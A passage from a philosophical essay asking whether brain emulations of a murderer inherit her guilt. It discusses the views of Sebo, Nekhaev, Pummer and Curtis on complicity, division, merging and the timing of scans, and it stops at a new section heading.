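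An emulation with Ana's malice and plans seems a good candidate for owning the murder. But Shoemaker's entry does not settle what ownership requires, so it does not establish that the emulation qualifies. His case of the copied memory is also a problem for the prosecutor. If copying one memory into someone's brain transfers no guilt, the prosecutor must explain why copying a whole mind into a computer would. Others doubt that responsibility can be separated from identity so easily. In *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, Gurba (2023) argues against Shoemaker and Olson that any view of what makes someone the same individual over time has ethical implications.

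*The practical importance of personal identity* suggests that responsibility depends on direct control through the will. Normally, people's decisions move only themselves, so they are responsible only for themselves, but replication could separate control from identity. Ana's decision on 7 March to go into hiding might well control what the emulation does on 9 March. But when Ana killed, her own decision moved her arm, not any decision of the emulation's. So this theory seems to connect the emulation more closely with Ana's escape than with the murder.

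The prosecutor wants the emulation to have the status that the philosopher Eric Wiland calls quasi-responsibility. In *Personal Identity and Quasi-Responsibility* (2000), he starts from the observation that people do not seem to hold anyone responsible for what others do, or at least not in the same way. He calls someone quasi-responsible for a murder if blame and punishment for it fall on them, whether or not they killed anyone. A murderer is usually quasi-responsible because he did it, but Wiland thinks we can imagine someone who is quasi-responsible and killed nobody. Like quasi-memory, the concept does not assume identity, so a court can ask whether the emulation should answer for the murder without first asking whether it is Ana, though the concept does not settle either question.

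### Sebo's short-lived agents

Sebo, in *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, argues that most ordinary responsibility would survive even if each agent lasted only a few seconds. By "agent" he means the unit that matters for morality, and he allows that a person may live for many years. He compares a person's successive agents to successive American presidential administrations. Each has little time, inherits its predecessors' projects and depends on its successors to finish what it starts, so it can share responsibility for things it did not do itself.

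One way to share responsibility is complicity. Sebo uses the idea that people act as a group if each does their part at least partly because they intend the group to succeed, even if they act at different times. Each member of a team of assassins, for example, is responsible at least for their own contribution. If Ana planned the scan as her getaway, and the emulation hides the weapon as she intended, it has taken part in her plan. But it joined in only after the victim was dead. Criminal law usually treats helping a killer afterwards as a separate offence, less serious than murder, and that seems to fit what this emulation did.

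Sebo's examples of infidelity support a similar distinction. In one, a man who is normally committed to his family has an affair in a setting that brings out another side of him, then goes home and lies about it. Sebo says his normal self is complicit in the cover-up but not in the affair. In another, the man could not have foreseen how a trip to Las Vegas would affect him, and he confesses as soon as he gets home. His normal self is not complicit at all, though he still has to take responsibility for making things right. An emulation that called the police on its first morning would be in much the same position as the second man.

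Sebo also points out that people sometimes cannot punish the guilty without harming the innocent. A woman who leaves a bad husband may hurt their children. Similarly, nobody can punish the part of a man that cheated without affecting the rest of him. This could help explain why prisons may hold people whose characters have changed since their crimes. The argument does not apply to Ana's emulation, because in Variant B the state can imprison the biological Ana without touching the computer, and in Variant A no guilty person is left to punish.

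A prosecutor could answer that if Sebo is right about agents, an ordinary prisoner is not the agent who committed the crime either. The emulation would be connected to the murder by nearly the same shared intentions and habits as Ana would have been a week later, so it would be unfair to treat them differently. This is reasonable, but it shows only that these agents are equally complicit, not that either one's complicity is enough to justify a 20-year sentence. If Ana's long sentence is justified because the state can reach the guilty agents only through the body they share with later ones, that reason does not apply when the only defendant is an emulation.

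### Anyone who would have done the same

Nekhaev proposes two ways of his own to convict the duplicate. In the first, he accepts that the duplicate is not guilty in the ordinary sense. He thinks a court should punish someone for another person's crime if there is no reasonable doubt that they would have done the same in the offender's place. An exact duplicate of Ana as she was when she killed seems to meet this condition.

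Nekhaev defends the proposal with a story about luck. X and Y want the same man dead and set out at the same moment from the same distance to kill him. Y's car breaks down, so X kills the man. In another possible world, X's car breaks down instead, and Y kills him. If luck should not decide whom the state punishes, the court must punish both X and Y or neither of them in either world. Nekhaev would punish both.

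But X and Y both decided to kill and set out to do it. Many legal systems would already punish Y for attempted murder, and one could think Y deserves as much punishment as X without believing that anyone deserves punishment for an act they never attempted. If the emulation is not Ana, it never attempted her crime. The story is a reason to ignore whether a car broke down when deciding what a defendant deserves, but not to ignore whether the defendant chose to commit a crime.

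The proposal also seems to allow punishing strangers, since any large city probably has a few people who would have killed the rival in Ana's position. Nekhaev replies that even with a complete description of Ana's circumstances, we could not prove beyond reasonable doubt what a different person would have done in them, whereas it is very hard to believe that her exact copy would have acted otherwise.

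That protects strangers only while the evidence is poor, and brain emulation could make the evidence much better. The police could scan a law-abiding man, place his emulation in a simulation of Ana's situation and run it a thousand times. If it killed every time, Nekhaev's condition would allow the state to imprison the man for a murder committed by a woman he had never met. One murder could then lead to hundreds of sentences. Most people would find this outrageous however good the evidence was, which suggests that lack of proof is not the main reason for not punishing strangers.

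It is also unclear what being "in the offender's place" includes. If it includes Ana's jealousy and her history with the rival, then almost anyone might have killed him, because they would have been almost exactly like Ana. If it includes only the room and the weapon, the result depends on the defendant's character. And if Ana hesitated until the last second, even a perfect copy might not have killed him. Under this proposal, the emulation of a determined killer would go to prison and the emulation of a hesitant one might go free, although neither emulation had killed anyone.

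Sebo gives a more modest account of what likeness to a wrongdoer can justify. He imagines identical twins with the same habits who both drive home drunk on the same night, and one of them runs over a child. Their family can fairly criticise the other twin for being someone who would have done the same, and be more wary of him, but Sebo says they are not blaming him for the child's death. Ana's family and neighbours could take a similar attitude to her emulation.

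### Likeness without a causal link

Psychological sequentialists, who think a matching mind can inherit guilt without any causal link, can draw on a case from the philosopher Douglas Ehring in which two people merge into one. If the two are different, it matters a great deal which of them supplies each trait, because that changes how the merged person behaves. It makes no difference if they are exact duplicates, because every person the merger could produce would think and act the same way. Nekhaev concludes that these possible people are equivalent as agents even though their causal histories differ.

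This shows that causal history may not affect what someone is like or would do next. But guilt is about what someone has done, and a causal connection could matter for that even if it left no trace in the person's behaviour. Similarly, a forged banknote would still be a forgery even if it were physically identical to a real one and bought just as much.

Because sequentialists usually prefer to punish the original while she is alive, Variant B has the same odd result as the case of Hitler's duplicate. Suppose the police arrest the biological Ana on 8 March and she dies of a heart attack the next morning. The emulation was not punishable at breakfast but is punishable by lunch. (If she died ten years later, the emulation might have changed too much to count as a match.)

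Noonan's *Personal Identity and Morality* discusses two principles that bear on this case. The first is essentially Desert Requires Identity, which conflicts with Sequentialism. The second, the intrinsicality of moral status, is that a being cannot lose its moral status because of its relations to others. This use of Sequentialism seems to violate the spirit of the second principle, as Pummer's principle about the irrelevance of other people would also suggest.

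A sequentialist could reply that someone's status often changes because someone else dies. A vice-president becomes president the moment the president dies, without changing in any other way. But people designed the presidency so that someone would always hold it. There seems to be no similar need for someone else to deserve punishment when the person who deserved it dies.

### Did Ana act on the emulation's behalf?

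Nekhaev's second proposal is that the duplicate really is guilty. It starts from the view of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, that a person can act either in their own name or as someone else's representative. Similarly, in agency law, an agent acts for a principal, who can be responsible for what the agent does. If you hire a killer, you are guilty of the murder even though someone else fired the gun.

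Nekhaev imagines that his gardener, with Nekhaev's silent approval, poisons a neighbour's goat that has been eating Nekhaev's azaleas. The gardener did the poisoning, and both men are to blame, but Nekhaev thinks only he, as the employer, should be punished and pay the neighbour. The questions of who did something, who is to blame, who should be punished and who must repair the damage can therefore have different answers.

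He then treats the first Hitler as the agent and the duplicate as the principal. He says the crimes served the duplicate's interests because it wanted a world in which they had happened and it was free and unpunished. In his view, the first Hitler committed the acts, but both men are fully guilty. By this reasoning, Ana killed the rival on behalf of an emulation that would not exist for another week.

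The obvious objection is that the emulation never appointed an agent. Nekhaev says that a principal does not need to control the agent or approve the particular act, but the legal rules he relies on involve something the principal did or allowed. For example, a principal may be bound by an unauthorised act if their conduct led the agent to believe it was authorised, or if they let someone keep claiming to represent them. On 1 March the emulation had done nothing that could mislead Ana. English courts have long held that a company cannot even ratify a contract that someone made on its behalf before the company was formed, and liability for murder is much more serious than liability under a contract.

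Nekhaev considers the related objection that the duplicate could not have prevented the crimes. He answers that it does not matter whether a principal was powerless because he did not exist or was trapped in a mine. But if the trapped man is responsible, it is because he had already given someone a job. Nekhaev adds that a person's later self cannot prevent what the earlier self does, yet can still be responsible for it. That is true, but the comparison helps only if the emulation is Ana's later self, and Nekhaev has assumed that it is a different person.

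Without appointment, control or approval, the only ground left for holding the principal guilty is that the crime benefited them. That would make far too many people guilty. If the rival's nephew inherits a house because of the murder, Ana served his interests too. Nekhaev could also require the beneficiary to share Ana's murderous attitudes, but a nephew who hated his uncle and is delighted by news of his death still did not murder him.

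Critics of this kind of liability also say that intentions do not transfer as easily as acts. Suppose an estate agent who likes red houses buys one for a client who doesn't care about colour. The client has bought a red house without intending to buy a red one. Nekhaev thinks he can set this problem aside because the duplicate has the same intentions as the original. However, murder requires an intention at the time of the killing. The emulation may have had a matching attitude when it woke up on 8 March, but it had no intentions on 1 March, when the killing took place.

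*Berhanu v. Metzger* (1990), which Nekhaev cites as a criminal conviction based on vicarious liability, was a civil suit. After skinheads killed an Ethiopian student in Portland, Oregon, a jury ordered the white supremacist leader Tom Metzger, his son and others to pay damages. The difference matters because vicarious liability, which makes one person answer for another's conduct, usually requires someone to pay money. The philosopher Win-Chiat Lee observes that the law may use it even for another's crime, but that people remain convinced that moral responsibility is personal. A prison sentence for murder expresses moral condemnation, so it is a poor candidate for an exception to that principle.

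### Restraint, treatment and restitution

A court might restrain a dangerous emulation to protect other people without finding it guilty, just as health authorities may quarantine a traveller who has caught a dangerous disease through no fault of her own. The murder would be relevant as evidence of the danger, because someone with almost exactly the emulation's character committed it a week before the scan.

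The case for restraint might still be weak. Ana's jealousy was aimed at one man, who is dead, and it may not endanger anyone else. Existing law also limits detention for dangerousness alone. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state could not keep a man in a psychiatric hospital just because he might be dangerous. He had been acquitted by reason of insanity but was no longer mentally ill. Ana was sane, so her emulation presumably is too. If it had the same protection as a human, a court could detain it only under a new statute or with evidence of an actual threat.

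Restraint would also have to differ from prison in practice. A quarantine ends when the patient stops being infectious, and its conditions should be no harsher than safety requires. A judge who restrained the emulation for 20 years because murder carries a 20-year sentence would be punishing it. Limiting the emulation's access to weapons or computer networks might protect the public well enough without isolating it from other people.

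Treatment is easier to justify if the emulation wants it. An emulation that remembers killing someone and is frightened by its own temper might welcome help, and it can be offered help without being treated as guilty. Compulsory treatment is harder to defend, because a bad temper is not an illness and the emulation has not yet harmed anyone. When someone commits a crime, the state does not normally force therapy on relatives with similar personalities.

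Restitution has the best support of these measures. Sebo imagines someone who inherits a large sum and then learns that their parents earned it by selling drugs. Many people would say the heir should return the money or, if that is impossible, give it to a cause that helps victims of the drug trade, although the heir did nothing wrong. In Nekhaev's example, a shop assistant drops a doughnut on a customer and the owner pays for the dry cleaning. Paying does not imply in either case that the payer committed the act.

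The victim's family could therefore ask the emulation to compensate them out of whatever it received from Ana. They would need to prove only that it holds property that should have gone first to the people she harmed, not that it is a murderer. Their claim probably does not extend to wages the emulation earns after the scan, even though it earns them with Ana's skills. If the inheritance does not cover the family's losses, an innocent emulation is no more obliged to pay the rest than any other heir.

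## If there are several copies, does each deserve the full sentence?

Suppose a court sentences a criminal to twenty years and he then divides into two people. Parfit asked in *Reasons and Persons* whether each should serve twenty years or only ten. He thought that each could deserve punishment as much as if he were the original criminal, and he quoted the philosopher David Wiggins: "a malefactor could scarcely evade responsibility by contriving his own fission". Neither remark settles how long each should serve.

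Variant C raises the same question for Ana's two emulations. If a lone emulation would be Ana, or would at least inherit her guilt, a judge could sentence each of the two to 20 years, sentence each to 10 years, or send only one to prison. Otherwise, neither emulation deserves any punishment.

### The multiplication argument

Pummer argues that three beliefs about punishment cannot all be true. Two came up earlier: Desert, which he applies even to wrongdoers who have repented, and Irrelevance of Others, the belief that another person's mere existence cannot change how much punishment someone deserves. The third, Irrelevance of Division, is that the total deserved punishment cannot grow merely because a person divides.

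Applied to Variant C, his argument runs as follows.

1. Ana deserves 20 years for the murder (Desert).
2. If the scan had produced only the first emulation, that emulation would deserve 20 years.
3. The existence of the second emulation cannot change what the first deserves (Irrelevance of Others), so in Variant C the first emulation deserves 20 years.
4. By the same reasoning, the second emulation deserves 20 years.
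5. The two emulations therefore deserve 40 years in total, although Ana deserved only 20.
6. Nothing but division has added the other 20 years, which contradicts Irrelevance of Division.

The emulations' lawyer might attack step 3 by saying that Ana has already been partly punished, because the division ended her life. Parfit thinks it irrational to regard division as anything like death, and suggests that anyone who does is confusing two with zero. In his view, each successor is related to the original in every way that matters in ordinary survival, and the extra years of life run at the same time. Pummer agrees, saying that if his brain were about to split, he would have no self-interested reason to take a pill that destroyed one half so that only the other survived. If division is no worse for Ana than waking up the next morning, a court can hardly credit it toward the sentence.

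A believer in desert also cannot simply exempt cases of division from Desert. A lone emulation is not a case of division, so it would deserve 20 years. If a technician then started a second emulation, the first would deserve nothing, so its desert would again depend on whether someone else exists.

The total deserved punishment can also grow without limit. In one of Pummer's examples, drunk drivers repeatedly hit the killer's successors, and a hospital grows each resulting half-brain back into a whole person. There are two people after one division, four after two and 1,024 after ten. If each deserves 20 years, a single murder leads to 20,480 years of deserved punishment. Pummer's example requires ten rounds of unlikely accidents, but duplicating an emulation only requires copying a file.

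| Emulations started from the scan | Term for each if they share 20 years | Total if each serves 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 40 years |
| 1,000 | about a week | 20,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | about 10 minutes | 20 million years |

### Ten years each

Splitting the sentence keeps the total at 20 years. Divided Desert, as Pummer calls this view, holds that when a person who deserves punishment divides, each successor deserves an equal share of it. Pummer finds it hard to reject Irrelevance of Others, as this view requires, because one successor would then deserve less punishment through the sheer luck of the other's survival.

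Emulation would make this luck easy to arrange. If Ana has the clinic start 1,000 emulations, each serves about a week and goes home. Before the scan, she has reason to care about each of them as she would about her own future, so she would be exchanging 20 years in prison for 1,000 lives with a bad week in each. A long sentence is severe largely because one person has to live through all of it. Nobody would do so here, although a defender of Divided Desert could point out that the emulations would still serve 20 years in total.

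Perhaps the discount should apply only when the offender did not plan the division. That would remove Ana's incentive, but the punishment an emulation deserves for the murder would then depend on why somebody later copied a file. Treating the evasion as a separate offence would be more natural.

Divided Desert also makes a just sentence depend on whether more copies are started later, which no judge can rule out on the day of sentencing. Suppose one emulation has served 15 of its 20 years when somebody finds the old scan and starts nine more. Ten emulations now share the sentence, so each deserves two years, and the state has kept the first one in prison for 13 years too long.

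Pummer suggests that a "Divided Debt" view of money owed might be reasonable even though Divided Desert is not. Luck can reduce what people owe, for example when a creditor forgives a loan or a stranger pays it off, so the luck of having a fellow successor might reduce it too. If Ana owed her victim's family $100,000, her two emulations could owe $50,000 each, but the family would then bear the risk that one of them could not pay. Courts often address this risk with ordinary joint wrongdoers by making each liable for the whole sum until the victim has received the full amount, and they could do the same here.

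People seem able to divide money between successors without first deciding which one is the original. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, gave 1,525 participants stories about accidents that split a person in two, and asked them to divide compensation money or settle inheritance claims. Most relied mainly on which successor had kept the person's memories and personality, and many said the original was both people at once. The two emulations in Variant C would keep the original's memories and personality equally well, which suggests equal shares. Participants did not have to divide a prison sentence, and those who thought both successors were the original might have given each the full term.

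### Sending one emulation to prison

If only one emulation goes to prison, someone serves the full 20 years and the total punishment does not grow. But the judge would need a reason to choose one over the other, and in Variant C there is none. One may have started a second earlier or run on the newer computer, but these differences are too trivial to determine who deserves 20 years.

The judge could draw lots to decide which emulation serves the sentence. That would be fair in the sense that each emulation had the same chance, but it would leave a person who deserves 20 years unpunished. It would also do little to discourage copying, because Ana could expect all but one of her successors to go free, whether she made two emulations or 1,000.

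Ana might try to settle the matter before the scan by deciding that one emulation will confess and the other will go free. Parfit discusses a similar plan, in which someone torn between an unpleasant duty and a tempting desire is about to divide, and intends one successor to do the duty and the other to enjoy himself. Parfit points out that this would not wholly solve the problem, because the successor given the duty would be just as torn and would want to know why he had to be the one. Both of Ana's emulations would remember the plan and want to be the one who went free.

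### Twenty years each

Giving each emulation 20 years is consistent with Desert and Irrelevance of Others, and conflicts only with the belief that division cannot increase the total punishment deserved. Pummer traces the appeal of that belief to a broader principle, the Fault Restriction, which holds that this total cannot grow unless there is more fault. Fault here covers bad acts, motives and character for which the person is to blame.

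This is why the killer in Pummer's example has repented. If he were still vicious, division would produce two vicious people, and one could argue that there was now more fault in the world. Because he has reformed, it produces two decent people, and no extra fault matches the extra punishment. Ana's emulations still have her temper and may be pleased that the rival is dead, so a prosecutor could claim that her case involves more fault. But being pleased about a murder is much less serious than committing one, and it could not justify another 20 years.

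Pummer allows that someone could reasonably give up the Fault Restriction on the ground that it loses its appeal when people divide, even though it seems right in ordinary cases. Ordinary sentencing offers some support for this. If two people plan and carry out a killing together, both can get 20 years, and nobody objects that this adds up to 40 years for one victim. Courts set no limit on the total punishment for each crime. The comparison is imperfect, though, because each accomplice did something wrong, whereas the second emulation adds no wrongdoing of its own.

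A stranger could also multiply the punishment. Suppose the rival's brother steals Ana's scan and starts 1,000 emulations out of spite. If each deserves 20 years, his theft gives the state a reason to impose 20,000 years of prison on beings who have only just been started and had no say in it. Desert, as Pummer defines it, holds only if other things are equal, so the state could agree that each emulation deserves its term and still decide that 20,000 years of misery is too much. But if the state then shortens everyone's sentence, making copies once again reduces the punishment each one receives.

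### Were there two murderers all along?

On David Lewis's view, described earlier, two murderers already shared Ana's body on 1 March, so together they deserved 40 years from the start. The scan would then separate them without adding to that total.

Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, defends a view of this kind. He imagines a society in which people can divide whenever they choose. If division ended a person's existence and the law punished only those who had committed the crime, wrongdoers could avoid punishment by dividing, so the law would not deter them. If two people were there all along, both survive the division, and the law can keep the rule that only those who committed the crime deserve punishment.

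Pummer thinks switching to Lewis's view mostly changes how the puzzle looks, and the puzzle does seem to remain. On this view, if someone will eventually make 1,024 emulations of Ana, then 1,024 people killed the rival on 1 March, and together they already deserved 20,480 years that evening. The amount of punishment deserved for a murder would then depend on how many times people copied a file years later.

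Rachael Briggs and Daniel Nolan, in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, show that such counting can go badly wrong when people add up benefits. Six people are sharing a pie. A sixth of the pie gives anyone 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. Next week, doctors will divide one of the six into 100 people. On Lewis's view, 100 people are already sitting in her chair. If she eats the whole pie, each of them gains 31 units, or 3,100 in total, while the other five people lose only 160. Someone who wanted to maximise happiness, counted person by person, would have to give her the whole pie.

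The same arithmetic produces strange results when applied to prison. Suppose Ana serves her 20 years before anyone scans her, and 1,000 emulations of her start running afterwards. Counted this way, the state punished 1,000 murderers by imprisoning one person, and it delivered 20,000 years of deserved punishment. But a toothache she had in her third year would also count as 1,000 toothaches, so the prison dentist should have treated her before everyone else.

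Briggs and Nolan doubt that Lewis's followers can avoid such results by counting people who share a stage as one person at that time. Someone who wants to make the world better has to add up welfare across all times, but Lewis's rule only counts people at a single time. They find it more promising to measure the well-being of person-stages instead of whole persons, so that a stage shared by several people counts once. Twenty years in prison before the scan then count as 20 years of suffering, however many emulations follow, and two separate 20-year terms after the scan count as 40.

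This seems the sensible way to measure how much the emulations suffer, and it does not depend on what anyone later does with the file. It also makes the disproportion easier to see, since the murder took place in one stretch of life and the punishment would take place in 1,024 separate ones. But Briggs and Nolan's method measures welfare, so a judge cannot use it to determine how much punishment any one emulation deserves.

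### What happens if copies merge

Pummer finds that giving each successor the full punishment raises a further problem when people merge. His examples involve people made of liquid metal who can flow into one body. Nobody knows whether software could combine two minds. Pummer assumes that two people must be very alike to merge successfully, so the best candidates would be two emulations that separated a few minutes ago.

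Suppose both of Ana's emulations deserve 20 years, and they merge. Pummer argues that the merged person deserves 20 years, not 40. On many theories of identity, the merged person is neither of the earlier two, for much the same reason that neither successor of a division is the original. Strictly speaking, then, punishing the merged person doesn't make either emulation worse off. Pummer says that it makes each of them "quasi-worse off", meaning that it would have made that emulation worse off if the other had not been involved. He thinks the difference between being worse off and quasi-worse off cannot matter for desert, because it again comes only from the logic of identity. So 20 years for the merged person count as 20 years for each emulation, and 40 years would punish each of them twice as much as it deserved.

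The view that merging does not add sentences together fits well with giving each emulation the full term. An offender who deserves 20 years can divide into copies that each deserve 20 years, and the person formed when they merge again also deserves 20 years. The view is harder to accept for unrelated offenders, because if a thousand repentant murderers merged, the resulting person would deserve only 20 years for a thousand murders.

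The problem arises when the people who merge deserve different punishments. Angela and Barbara are two of Pummer's liquid-metal people. Angela planned and committed a murder and deserves 20 years, while Barbara killed on impulse and deserves 15. To make them similar enough to merge, someone uses a machine to make Barbara seem to remember planning the murder Angela committed. Barbara still deserves only 15 years, because the memory came from the machine and not from any planning she did. The two then merge into Carol.

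Any sentence for Carol will be too long for Barbara or too short for Angela. A judge might choose the average, 17.5 years, or something a little lower if it is worse to punish too much than too little. If a million murderers who each deserve 20 years merged with one who deserves 15, it would seem wrong to give the resulting person only 17.5 years, since that would under-punish a million people for the sake of one. The average across all of them is almost exactly 20 years, so the number of people who merge seems to matter.

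In Pummer's final case, Angela divides into a million people, who merge with Barbara a few seconds later to form Dorothy. If each of Angela's million successors deserves 20 years, and if numbers matter, Dorothy should get almost 20 years, compared with about 17.5 for Carol. Yet the only difference between Dorothy and Carol is that Angela was briefly a million people, none of whom did anything wrong in that time.

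Pummer supports this reaction with another version of the case, in which the million successors first merge with one another. The person they form deserves 20 years, as Angela did, so when that person merges with Barbara, the resulting person should deserve the same punishment as Carol. It can hardly matter whether Barbara joins during the successors' merger or just after it, so Dorothy should not deserve more than Carol either.

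One could reply that division increases the total punishment deserved only if the successors are going to stay apart. Pummer asks us to imagine that the state could fit 20 years' worth of punishment into the few seconds before the merger. On this reply, the state should punish the million people if they would otherwise remain separate, but much less, or not at all, if they are about to merge. He finds it implausible that what they deserve now depends on whether they will merge a moment later. He concludes that every solution has a drawback, and that believers in desert have some reason to reconsider it.

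Merging might also give offenders a way to shorten their sentences. If Ana's emulation merged with an innocent one, a court that averaged what the two deserve would impose 10 years. An emulation from a scan made before the murder would be a good candidate for the merger, if it is innocent. Pummer calls such cases tragic because any punishment of the merged person also punishes the innocent one, while acquittal lets a murderer go.

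### Curtis's reply

Benjamin Curtis (2015), in *There's No Need to Rethink Desert*, thinks the puzzle about Dorothy comes from stating Desert carelessly. People deserve a given amount of punishment only for particular acts. Someone who has committed a murder and a robbery might deserve 20 years for the murder and another six for the robbery. Courts likewise convict on separate counts.

Dorothy's case is simple once the acts are on record, because the number of people who merge matters only if it adds acts. Each of Angela's million successors deserves 20 years, but all for the same murder. When they merge with Barbara, they become Dorothy, who has two crimes to answer for, one planned and one impulsive. Carol has the same two crimes to answer for, so she and Dorothy should get the same sentence. If a million different murderers merged with Barbara, there would be a million and one crimes,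 and Curtis agrees that a harsher sentence would then be appropriate.

Curtis admits that his solution has a drawback. Suppose a judge arrives just before the merger and sees Barbara beside a million people who each deserve 20 years. It may seem odd that the judge has to ask whether these people were all one person a minute ago. Curtis thinks this reaction is unreliable. In the real world, people who deserve punishment have always done their own separate deeds, so we are not used to checking whether two people deserve it for the same deed. He also notes that the reaction would count against Pummer, since a judge who looked only at the present would expect Dorothy to get more than Carol.

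This is a good answer to the merging puzzle, and a believer in desert can accept it while giving up very little. It does not reduce the total punishment, because Curtis keeps the view that each successor deserves the full punishment for the original act. Ana's two emulations still deserve 20 years each for one murder, and 1,024 emulations still deserve a combined 20,480 years.

His point might make that total less troubling than it looks. If desert always links a particular person to a particular act, nobody in Variant C deserves 40 years; two people each deserve 20. However, Curtis holds that a million people who share one crime bring only one crime's worth of desert to the merged person. One could ask why the single crime should limit the punishment after they merge but not while they are separate.

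He would presumably answer that there are then many people to consider, each with their own claim. He says something close to this about a case in which a court must give everyone the same sentence. If a million successors of a murderer who deserves 20 years are sentenced with one person who deserves 15, and the successors never merge, he agrees that the shared sentence should be higher than it would be for just two people. Making a million copies of one offender could therefore lengthen a lesser offender's time in prison, even though no one had committed another crime. Curtis suspects that this concerns fairness between people, not desert. Even if so, the lesser offender would still serve the extra time.

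### Paused, deleted and synchronised emulations

Pummer and Curtis write about living bodies and liquid metal. Software would add difficulties, because people can store it, erase it and run it on several machines at once.

Suppose the clinic keeps ten copies of Ana's scan and runs only one. Under Divided Desert, the court would have to decide whether stored copies count. If they do, an offender can shorten her sentence by filling a disk with files nobody will ever run. If they don't, the sentence changes whenever somebody starts one. The full-term rule avoids this, since a stored copy has no effect on the sentence of a running one. Believers in desert would not have to start a stored copy to punish it, because they could hold that punishment becomes due only if someone starts it. An emulation paused halfway through its sentence is more like a prisoner in a coma, who still has time to serve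 but is not serving it in any sense that matters to him.

Deleting copies causes similar trouble. A technician could start 1,000 emulations and erase 999 of them a second later. If each emulation's share were fixed when the copies were made, the survivor would serve about a week. If the court recalculated the shares after each deletion, the survivor would serve the full 20 years, but an accident to one emulation would lengthen another's imprisonment. Suppose two emulations are serving 10 years each, and a fire destroys one after the first year. The survivor would take on its nine remaining years and have 18 left instead of nine. If each emulation deserves 20 years for the murder, the fire does not change the survivor's sentence.

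The hardest case may be two emulations that run in step. If two computers run the same program with exactly the same inputs, every thought on one has an exact match on the other. A prison might do this so that an inmate's mind would continue if one machine failed. If each machine produces its own conscious person, a 20-year sentence imposes 40 years of imprisonment in total, though the prison records only 20. But if exactly matching experiences count only once, the second machine adds no punishment, and even a thousand emulations in step would together serve only one sentence.

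Pummer's treatment of Angela and Barbara suggests that he would count two identical emulations as two people. In his original story, Angela and Barbara grow up in separate but identical environments and match in every detail from 2951 to 2999, yet he treats them as two people throughout. Measuring person-stages would probably give the same answer, because two machines in different rooms do not share a stage as Lewis's overlapping people do. Someone who counts matching experiences only once also has to explain why the amount of punishment should double when one emulation receives a letter, the other doesn't, and their thoughts diverge.

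It seems safer, then, to assume that every running copy suffers separately. A prison that assumed this would run each inmate on only one machine and store any backups without running them.

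## Does it matter when the scan was made or what the emulation remembers?

The date of the scan matters a great deal, because an emulation can inherit only what its original had thought and done by then. Memory of the crime matters much less, at least in law, since courts regularly try people who say they don't remember the crime. The effect of a change in character is more disputed. Some philosophers think it can reduce the blame or punishment a person deserves. If they are right, an offender who can edit her own mind may be able to make herself less deserving of either.

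We assume for now that an emulation is answerable for whatever Ana was answerable for at the moment of the scan. If that is false, no emulation is guilty of her crime, whenever the scan was made.

### Four dates for the scan

Suppose that on 10 February Ana first thinks of killing her rival. By 25 February she has bought a knife and watched his flat. She kills him on 1 March, and a court convicts her in November.

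| Date of the scan | Intention the emulation inherits | Acts in its past |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February (Variant D) | None, though it has her temper and jealousy | None connected with the murder |
| 25 February | To kill the rival | Buying the knife and watching the flat |
| 8 March (Variants A, B and C) | The intention she acted on | The murder |
| After the conviction | The intention she acted on | The murder, and any part of the sentence she has served |

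In Variant D the emulation is innocent for the same reason that Hitler's duplicate is not to blame for the original's later jaywalking. It makes no difference when the emulation is started. Even if the clinic runs the February scan ten years after the murder, the emulation still comes from a woman who had not thought of killing anyone when she was scanned.

Old scans could therefore offer a better escape than Variant A. Someone who backs up her mind every month could commit a murder, destroy her own brain that evening and leave instructions to run last month's backup. She would lose a few weeks of memories, which might not bother her much. The escape works best if she decides to kill after making the backup, because otherwise the file contains that decision.

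Prosecutors would also have to prove when the scan took place. A date stamp is easy to change, but an emulation that knows the result of an election held on 20 February did not come from a scan made on 1 February.

The date of the scan still matters after a conviction. Suppose the clinic stores the scan of 8 March, the biological Ana serves all 20 years, and the clinic scans her again on the day of her release. An emulation from the later scan would remember the whole sentence and have nothing left to serve, while one from the earlier scan would remember the murder but no punishment. On Pummer's view that another person's existence cannot change what someone deserves, the emulation from the earlier scan seems to deserve the full term, even though Ana has already served it.

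### A plan without the act

The 25 February scan is the hardest to judge. If it is non-destructive, the biological Ana can go on to kill the rival while the emulation, which woke up with the same plan, does nothing.

Pummer discusses a similar case, Divide and Rob, in which he knows he is about to divide. He intends one successor, Lefty, to rob a bank and the other, Righty, to write a cheque to a malaria charity. Both do as he intended. Righty may seem to deserve punishment because of Lefty's robbery.

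Pummer thinks this gets the reason wrong. Righty might deserve punishment because he is the continuer of someone who formed a bad intention, and Lefty's crime could be evidence of that intention. Righty might also deserve punishment for warning nobody, if he knew about the robbery. But Pummer finds it implausible that whether Lefty robbed the bank could by itself change how much punishment Righty deserves.

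The same reasoning applies to Ana. If the biological Ana had broken her leg on 28 February and the rival had lived, the emulation would still have the same past and the same plan. Whatever it deserves for that plan should therefore not depend on whether she killed him. Guilt for the killing itself belongs to the biological Ana, who carried it out after the two separated.

The cases differ in that Pummer never meant Righty to rob anything, whereas Ana's emulation wakes up intending to kill the rival. If the emulation keeps that intention for a week, it has a bad intention of its own, but if it is horrified and drops the plan soon after waking, it has only inherited one.

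Criminal law would probably treat the emulation more leniently than Pummer's reasoning allows, because it does not punish a bare intention. For an attempt, the Model Penal Code requires a "substantial step" towards the crime, and its examples include scouting the intended crime scene. English law requires an act that is more than merely preparatory. Ana may already have committed attempted murder in some American states by watching the flat, but probably not in England. An emulation that inherited her guilt would be guilty of no more than that. The Code also gives a defence to people who completely and voluntarily give up their criminal purpose, which might protect an emulation that warned the rival.

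Conspiracy requires an agreement with someone else, so Ana did not conspire by planning the killing alone before the scan. Even if two people shared her body then, as Lewis's view holds, they had a single train of thought and made no agreement with each other. But if the emulation and the biological Ana talk on 26 February and agree that the biological Ana will do the killing, a prosecutor could charge them with conspiracy, provided they are now two people. Following *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), US federal courts can also convict a conspirator of foreseeable crimes that a partner commits to further the plan. The emulation could then be guilty of the murder because of the agreement it made after the scan, not because of the plan it inherited.

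If the emulation keeps quiet about a planned crime, its liability depends on the country. English and American law generally don't require people to report a planned crime, while German law punishes people who receive credible information about a planned murder and fail to report it in time.

### An emulation that has forgotten the murder

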